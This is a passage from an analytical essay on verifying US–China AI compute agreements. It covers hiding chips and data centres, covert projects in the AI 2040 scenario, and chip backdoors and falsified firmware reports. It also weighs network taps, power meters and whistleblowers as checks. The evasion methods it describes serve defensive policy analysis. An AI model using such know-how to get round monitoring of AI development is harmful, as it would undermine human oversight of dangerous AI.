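On that reading, the 79,000 H100-equivalents that could break a 10²⁷ limit in a year are about one in 255 of the world's stock. For a limit of 10²⁵, inspectors could miss no more than one in 25,000, and for 10²⁴, one in 250,000. An inventory that misses one chip in 255 is at least imaginable, but missing only one in 250,000 would be remarkable for any worldwide inventory, let alone one where some owners are trying to cheat. To enforce the stricter limits, inspectors would have to find the places where people were using the missing chips.

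### Finding a hidden data centre

Chips need power and cooling, and the cooling equipment of a large data centre is visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this visible evidence disappears as sites get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
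| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious.

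The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed the four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can find sites down to 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis. They point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

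A program that recognises every large data centre could still be a poor way to search a country, because it might also flag other buildings. If a country had a million candidate buildings and the program wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads. They would need other evidence to decide which flagged buildings to visit.

Electricity records could help inspectors find a hidden data centre, because data centres usually draw the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A hidden site drawing 0.1 megawatts would look like millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, and in some countries the utility belongs to the government they are inspecting. The site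 might not use the grid at all. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

The sites in Clymer's sample were not deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a state might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. Baker and colleagues say their search methods would struggle to find underwater data centres or other hidden sites with careful secrecy. They suggest asking the suppliers of other data-centre equipment, since a cluster needs many specialised components besides the chips. They also recommend checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. Such a room would be hard to notice from outside, because an extra 10 megawatts is only 2% of the load at a 500-megawatt site.

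Domestic chips should be easier to find than newer foreign ones, because they generally use more power for the same work. If a state's chips were half as efficient as the H100, a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw 10 megawatts, enough for Clymer's program to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site with chips three years newer than the H100 could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents. A state could therefore keep far more computing power in sites below 10 megawatts by using smuggled Nvidia chips than by using its own.

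### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, uses a different standard for hidden chips. They matter if a secret project could use them to overtake the declared projects, not merely to break a training limit. In the scenario's Plan A, the United States and China agree to control new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

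The project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace others through sellers' records. The estimate looks optimistic beside Epoch AI's search, which used public sources to look only for large sites and found the facilities that house just 15% of the world's chips. Under Plan A, by contrast, owners would have to declare their chips, and both governments would open their records.

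The remaining 1.5% is closer to a bad case than to a typical one. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States does its part competently. This is an 80% interval, so there is an estimated one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

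The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. That is plausible if Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia are right. Nvidia would add 23 million in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028 to a starting stock of about 20 million. If it also added about 50 million in 2027, the total would be around 190 million. The table shows how many chips each hidden share represents and how long those chips would take to perform 10²⁷ operations at 40% utilization.

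| Case | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 145 days |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 58 days |
| Median, as readers quoted it after publication | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 19 days |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 10 days |

Even the smallest of these projects would break the loosest published training limit within five months. The authors still think Plan A could work, because the declared projects would be so much larger. In the scenario, about half the world's computing power goes into AI research and development, giving the declared projects about 200 times as much as the covert one. Alexander reports that a state with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better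 successors.

The declared projects' advantage could shrink once they pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems reach the level of the best human experts, because a covert project could keep going. The authors answer that by 2040 new technology, such as lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without exposing secrets, would make both governments very confident that no covert project existed. Researchers still have to develop these tools, but the authors think somebody would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents without them.

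Plan A relies on audits to prevent secret production, with each side sending auditors to the other's factories. Alexander calls control of the chip supply easy, since the few companies involved are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. The audits would cover only declared factories. An undeclared line would add to the covert project's chips every year, while the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% describes only what China could have when the agreement begins. The small line described above could make about 150,000 H100-equivalents a year, which would enlarge the scenario's covert project by 30% in the first year.

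China may also already have enough undeclared chips for such a project. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into the country, which is more than the covert project has in the scenario. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and collecting them would create new evidence. But the sellers' records that Plan A relies on would often show the wrong location for these chips.

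Members of the paper's team had different intuitions about covert projects, and the team remains substantially uncertain. Some readers doubted that either government would attempt one, because both would be afraid of advanced AI. Others replied that this fear would only lead the two governments to agree on a lower ceiling, and each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it.

### Better algorithms

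The number of chips needed for a dangerous model will fall as researchers find more efficient ways to train. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a yearly rate, but if, for illustration, the necessary computing power halved every year, a model that 79,000 H100-equivalents can train in a year today would need about 2,500 after five years and fewer than 80 after ten. An agreement that started with the loosest training limit would have to adopt the strictest one within a decade to prevent the same model. Alexander thinks agreements between governments that don't trust each other will become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model.

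In a discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one critic argued that controls on large data centres can't prevent extinction if researchers remain free to publish more efficient algorithms. Others pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. One participant estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on having a lot of computing power, so a small laboratory would be unlikely to discover a much more efficient method by itself.

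Even if that estimate is right, a covert project could copy other people's discoveries. Plan A requires AI research to be open, so a hidden laboratory would quickly learn of a breakthrough at a declared one, but it would not gain access to new chips at a declared data centre. Plan A therefore proposes that declared projects improve mainly by using more chips, with tight limits on new algorithms.

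Governments would then have to verify limits on research as well as on hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this. Some would help inspectors look for covert projects, while others would monitor high-risk organisations, check how declared chips are used or limit the spread of knowledge. The paper ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so it gives little indication of how much they would slow progress. Research is also harder to count than chips, because one person can explain a new training method to another in a conversation.

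### Training across several sites

A state could divide its chips between small data centres to make them harder to find. Eight sites of just under 10 megawatts each could hold the 79,000 H100-equivalents needed to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year. Training one model across those sites would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre.

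The largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That is a good reason to doubt that a state could secretly train a leading model this way today. But if a leading model takes 10²⁷ operations, a run at 0.1% of that scale would take 10²⁴, which is the draft treaty's limit. A government could also lay its own fast cables between a few sites, which should make decentralised training easier than it is for volunteers using the ordinary internet.

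Phones and home computers are a much less likely route. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world, and no government could use that many without anyone noticing.

### Chips that wear out

A covert project that needs more than a decade also has to replace its chips. One reader of *AI 2040* guessed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a state with no new supply would lose most of its hidden computing power long before the decade ended. It could run the chips less to make them last, but then they would do less work.

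A secret production line could replace chips as they wear out. If every chip lasted exactly five years, a line that made 150,000 H100-equivalents a year could keep 750,000 in operation indefinitely, more than the scenario's covert project starts with. At the higher defect density of a new line, 0.5 defects per square centimetre, it could keep about 230,000 in operation. Secret production could therefore matter more for sustaining a covert project than for starting one.

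### Growing or freezing the declared stock

Under a fixed training limit, the amount of declared computing power does not affect how many hidden chips it takes to break the agreement, but that amount matters a great deal if the danger is that a covert project might overtake the declared ones. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of a world total of 20 million, but 0.05% of 200 million. The declared projects could stay further ahead if they kept adding chips.

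Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this growth is itself dangerous, because as more companies and countries accumulate chips and software, more of them could start an intelligence explosion, and it would happen faster. Forethought thinks a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. If the agreement collapsed, the race would also be more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. An owner might then break the agreement by suddenly putting declared chips to a forbidden use.

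Some participants in the discussion of Plan A prefer to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. One of them thought this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limiting supply would leave fewer declared chips for anyone to misuse, but hidden production would matter more. A secret line making 150,000 H100-equivalents a year would increase a world total of 200 million by less than 0.1% a year, but would add 0.75% if governments had frozen the total at 20 million. Better algorithms would also make each secretly produced chip more useful.

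## Can chips be verified when the state that made them is not trusted?

Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would run many accelerators from its own designers. Inspectors who relied on verification features built into those chips would have to trust a designer from the country under inspection, whose government could order it to cheat. Chinese inspectors in American data centres would have to trust circuits designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, while American inspectors in Chinese data centres would have to trust circuits designed by Huawei and made by SMIC. If the feature is foreign, the inspected country also has reason to distrust it, because it could be used for spying, as Chinese regulators suggested about Nvidia's H20.

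Baker and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which a country's chip designers, fabs, cloud companies and users all help their government deceive the inspectors. Ordinary computer security usually assumes that at least one of them is honest. For example, a company that orders chips from a foundry has good reason to check that the foundry built what it ordered, but nobody makes that check if both companies are part of the deception.

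### Hidden circuits and false reports

A hardware backdoor is a hidden alteration that lets someone bypass a chip's normal rules. An engineer could add one to the design, or a fab could do so during production. In a verification feature, the backdoor might accept a second, secret licence key, or stop the operation counter when the chip receives a particular sequence of instructions. The chip would pass ordinary tests because the testers wouldn't know the sequence.

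A state that holds the signing keys could also cheat without a backdoor, by making its chips misreport their firmware. Inspectors would compare a fingerprint of the firmware with a reference value, but the inspected side would have supplied that value. Malicious firmware could also report the fingerprint of the approved version.

The two sides could partly remedy this by calculating the reference values together on a computer they had both secured, and by cancelling the designer's authority to sign new firmware. Neither step would help if the silicon itself contained a backdoor.

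Ansari considers compromise of the supply chain the most serious threat from states, because a change to a chip's design affects the whole production run. A government laboratory can open a finished chip and rewire it with a beam of ions, but it couldn't plausibly do this to thousands of chips.

Security features have often failed even when their makers were trying to keep attackers out. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data in use and checking firmware.

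### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" for verifying an agreement. Each is meant to suffice by itself if fully built, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely.

| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Secure boot and signed records of the chip's work | Some versions in use, but not secure against states | Untrusted makers; flawed chips may need replacing |
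| Network taps | Separate devices that record data passing between chips | Analysis of the data is an unsolved problem | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters, combined with repeat runs of declared work | Several unsolved technical problems | Imprecise, and requires trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Could start soon | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
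| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The team found a plausible answer to every problem it identified, but it worked mostly from the literature and 18 expert interviews, and few of the answers have been tested in practice. It expects states to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers are also designed to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not a secret cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

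### Comparing a finished chip with an open design

One way to trust a rival's chip is to agree on the design of its security circuits, publish it, and cut up some finished chips to see whether they match. FlexHEG, a design by James Petrie and colleagues, would put these circuits in a separate "guarantee processor", enclosed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, to monitor everything going in and out. Its designers recommend starting from existing open-source security designs. Nobody has manufactured a version yet. Ansari reports that the designers are confident one is feasible, but that early versions may have weaker security and strong physical protection could take several years.

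To check a finished chip, a laboratory removes its layers one at a time and images each with an electron microscope. Engineers compare the images with the declared layout, then check that the layout implements the published circuit. Chip companies already use these methods to investigate faults and patent disputes.

An advanced chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could take 100 copies and grind each down to a different layer. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, this would destroy $2 million worth of chips. That is small compared with the cost of a data centre, but the microscopes and analysis would add to it.

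Scanning only the security block would be faster and reveal fewer trade secrets, but inspectors would also have to confirm that the block controls the rest of the chip. A maker could include an exact copy of the agreed circuit and still let the arithmetic units run without it.

Some backdoors may not show up in a scan. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft published to invite criticism, reports that researchers have made backdoors by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and according to the draft it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing research that suggests careful scans of selected areas might find even subtle alterations. Searching a whole chip with 80 billion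 transistors would still be much harder than finding a backdoor in a known area.

The history of nuclear arms control supports the more cautious view. Researchers in that field spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and, according to the draft, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review quoted in the draft found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

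### How many chips would inspectors have to test?

A backdoor in the masks appears in every die printed with them, so inspectors would need to test only a few chips, and the hard part would be recognising the backdoor. But a maker could use two sets of masks and mix altered chips with unaltered ones, and inspectors would then need a sample large enough to be likely to include an altered chip.

If a share *p* of the declared chips is altered and inspectors test *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

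1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors test 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is about the same whether there are 100,000 chips in total or a million.

The result assumes that the test always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of altered chips, 300 tests have a 78% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95%. If the test can't detect the alteration at all, inspectors will find nothing even if they test every chip.

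The sample also has to be larger if a small number of altered chips could break the agreement. Suppose China declared all of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents, but used some altered chips for a forbidden year-long training run. The table uses the training limits from the proposals discussed earlier and treats all the chips as equally fast.

| Training limit (operations) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of declared chips | Tests for a 95% chance of detection |
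|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 9% | about 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.09% | about 3,300 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.009% | about 33,000 |

If each test destroyed a $20,000 chip, testing to the strictest limit would cost about $660 million in chips, a little over 2% of Huawei's output for the year, and testing to the loosest would cost $640,000.

Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves from working racks and make sure nobody swapped them on the way to the laboratory. Even a perfect test of every declared chip would not reveal chips that the state had never declared.

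### Supervising the factory

Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. They would check the masks against the agreed layout, make sure the fab used only those masks, and supervise the installation of each chip's keys. Inspectors already in the fab to count chips could do some of this work.

An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The change needs several approvals and is recorded, and the company tests the new chips for anomalies. These procedures make it hard for one employee to add a backdoor secretly. They offer less protection against a government that can give orders to the whole company, although anyone involved might still disclose the change.

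Inspectors would also have to understand the manufacturing process well enough to notice a small change, such as an altered dopant. Both SMIC and TSMC would be reluctant to reveal their processes in that much detail. Baker and colleagues list supervised manufacture among the more technically ambitious options.

The working draft recommends that researchers put much less effort into accelerators that both rivals can trust. Each state would instead build a few simple devices that it trusts, and the two sides would compare results. These devices could use far simpler chips than an accelerator, and installing them wouldn't require replacing the accelerators.

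### Recording the traffic between chips

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. In a data centre, an optical splitter can do this by sending part of the light from one glass fibre into another. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use these copies without seeing the inspected side's secrets:

1. A simple device calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the data, for each batch of traffic.
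2. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. The inspected side keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the inspected side has to supply the matching data to computers in a sealed room at the data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers check the data and repeat the calculation. One belongs to each side, and a third party supplies the other.
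5. The result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Both sides can observe everything that leaves the tap or the sealed room, so the inspecting side can't secretly send out a rival's model. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the splitters and the one-way links, which they can examine under a microscope.

A tap's location affects how hard it is to install and how much it reveals. The fastest links run directly between accelerators, at 0.4 terabytes a second per chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix. At that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte disk every 2.5 seconds, so it would have to sample the data or process it immediately. Chipmakers also keep the designs of these links secret, and tapping all of them would require redesigning some of the hardware. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach, but they reveal less, and work that stays inside one server may never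 cross them.

The draft therefore proposes starting with taps on the links into and out of groups of a few hundred accelerators, about the size of CloudMatrix, which has 384. These links carry users' prompts and the model's answers, so tapping them could reveal which model was running. Monitoring training would require taps on faster links or a monitored area as large as the whole cluster.

Nobody has solved the main analytical problem, which is to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared. Encryption makes this harder unless the owner gives the decryption keys to computers it supervises. Taps also fail if data can leave by another route, such as a radio signal or a disturbance on a power cable. According to the draft, it is realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them.

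Work on the hardware is at an early stage. According to the draft, the engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether simple splitters can work on very fast links. Academic researchers have used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Nobody has built a version with its logic fixed in the circuits, which would be harder to compromise and which rival states would probably want.

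The draft sets a target for the system to add less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware, but this is not an estimate based on a finished design. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the target proves realistic, adding external devices to the same chips would cost less than $12 billion, and ideally less than $1.2 billion.

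### Power meters and repeated work

Inspectors could also check whether the declared work accounts for all the time and electricity a cluster used. Power meters would show when the chips were running. Trusted computers would rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work to confirm that it gives the declared results.

The owner of a training run saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them, and check whether the first turns into the second. An owner might try to fake the record by joining pieces of different runs or by arranging the training data to produce a chosen result. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random data order. But reinforcement learning often generates new data during training, so nobody can randomize the order of all the data beforehand.

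Power use gives only a rough idea of how much arithmetic a chip has done. Depending on the workload and the software, accelerators can achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their rated speed.

Small errors in the estimated speed can hide a large violation. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents spends 90 days on a declared training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, apparently at 40% of its rated speed. If the owner has secretly improved its software and reaches 50%, the run takes only 72 days. The cluster can then perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ other operations in the remaining 18 days, almost eight times the draft treaty's training limit. Inspectors could assume that every owner reaches 50%, but an honest owner that reached only 40% would seem to have 18 days of unexplained work.

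A maker from the inspected country could also understate its chips' speed. If Huawei's chips were 20% faster than declared, inspectors would count a cluster of 12,000 H100-equivalents as 10,000. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or working out the true speed from a scan of the circuits.

Another problem with repeating Huawei's work on trusted machines is that software written for Ascend chips doesn't run on American ones without changes. An ordinary computer could simulate an Ascend chip, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using a real one. The working draft instead proposes using an untrusted Ascend chip. A small trusted device would give the chip the inputs but not the declared result, then compare the chip's output with that result. This would prevent a backdoored chip from simply returning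 the declared result.

Exact comparison may be easier than experts once expected, at least for models already in use. The draft reports that an unoptimised proof-of-concept program exactly reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model, using recorded details such as the software version and the number of requests processed together. One reader of the draft argued that a whole data centre would be much harder, because any change to the software could break the match. The reader later accepted that a deployed model's answers can be reproducible, but still considered training much harder.

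Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could remove the need for trusted computers. They let an owner prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. The draft cites a test in which one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% sure that no more than about 0.03% of the recorded answers were false. The method would not reveal work the owner did not record.

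False alarms could undermine all of these checks. If inspectors screened a million pieces of work a day and wrongly flagged only 0.01%, they would have 100 false alarms to investigate daily. A cheating state could blame a real violation on a software fault, and inspectors who had seen thousands of faults might believe it. According to the draft, the two sides would need an agreed procedure for deciding whether an alarm was a fault or a deliberate violation, but it doesn't yet provide one.

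### People who know about a violation

People who know about a violation can reveal it whichever chips it used, and asking them needs no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. A covert project would also need people to build its data centre, and a secret backdoor would involve chip designers and manufacturing staff.

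Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side should regularly send employees to a nearby office that inspectors control. Everybody would go, so a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could show employees some of the state's declarations and ask whether they match what the employees know. An employee who has never heard of a violation might still notice, for example, that a declaration gives the wrong number of chips for a training run.

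The more people a violation involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. A state would choose its most loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower. AI systems that take over engineering work could make these teams even smaller.

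Interviews may catch people who would never report a violation voluntarily, because a group hiding one has to keep its false story consistent. Reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can work without the inspected state's permission. They may find an undeclared building or a suspicious purchase, but this seldom reveals what a computer calculated. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification without that state's cooperation is of limited use for rules on computation. Baker and colleagues see more promise in it, though they also call its effectiveness unclear. The two views are compatible if an agency has an informant inside the project who could know what the computers are doing.

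### Checking declared chips that lack the feature

Inspectors can verify a declared chip even if it has no built-in verification features. Network taps and power meters attach to the cables around the accelerator, so they work even on an Ascend chip with no trustworthy security circuits. A state that refuses to put a foreign off-switch in its chips could therefore still let inspectors monitor its data centres.

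The inspecting side would lose some precision and any way to switch the chips off remotely, so it could detect a violation but would need other means to stop it. The data centre would also need guards, cameras and regular inspections, because the owner could otherwise run a cable around the tap.

Harack and colleagues think such a system could be ready within a few years. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their proposals combines special-purpose verification devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential calculations. They are much less optimistic about rules for AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years.

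Baker and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the task. They assume that states can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing power needed. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They are more optimistic about effort, since they assume a five-year programme on a scale that governments have not yet begun. They found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

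Off-chip devices also work only if inspectors know where the chips are. One reader of the draft commented that the system would fail if a state could build data centres without the inspecting side knowing. The author agreed and called the problem very important, but the design does not address it. Inspectors would still need the factory accounts and searches for hidden sites discussed earlier, or information from people inside the covert project.

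### Will the mechanisms be ready in time?

Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for long, which would limit the time for putting hardware rules in place. The paper puts the end of the favourable period at about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

The table assumes that work began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, and uses the earlier estimates of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for deployment.

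| | Period ends about 2032 | Period ends about 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development, widespread by late 2031 | Just in time | About four years to spare |
| Slow development, widespread by early 2034 | About two years late | About two years to spare |

The argument is a good reason to start soon, but the closing dates are less definite than they appear in the table. They combine two trends. Training across many sites makes violations harder to detect, while new fabs in countries under export controls weaken the power to require a feature. The second trend has no single end date. The United States and its allies already can't require a feature in the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. But if sales of scanners to China stopped, Nick Brown's group expects Chinese production to stay at around a tenth of American production through 2035. In that case, the allies could still require features in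 most of the world's new accelerators after Ansari's pessimistic date.

Four years may also be too long an estimate for deployment, because the number of chips is growing so fast. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, and Nvidia's output in 2027 falls between the forecasts for 2026 and 2028, nearly four-fifths of the world's computing power at the end of 2028 will be in chips less than two years old. At that rate of growth, a feature added to every new chip could be in most of the stock within two years. The older chips would still amount to more than 40 million H100-equivalents and would need to be replaced or monitored from outside. An agreement that froze chip production would stop new chips from displacing the old ones, so the feature would have to be in use before the freeze.

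Off-chip verification depends less on who controls chip manufacturing, because each side can make its own taps and meters. But its errors will matter more as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, then after five years the 18 spare days in the earlier example would be enough to produce a model that takes about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations today.
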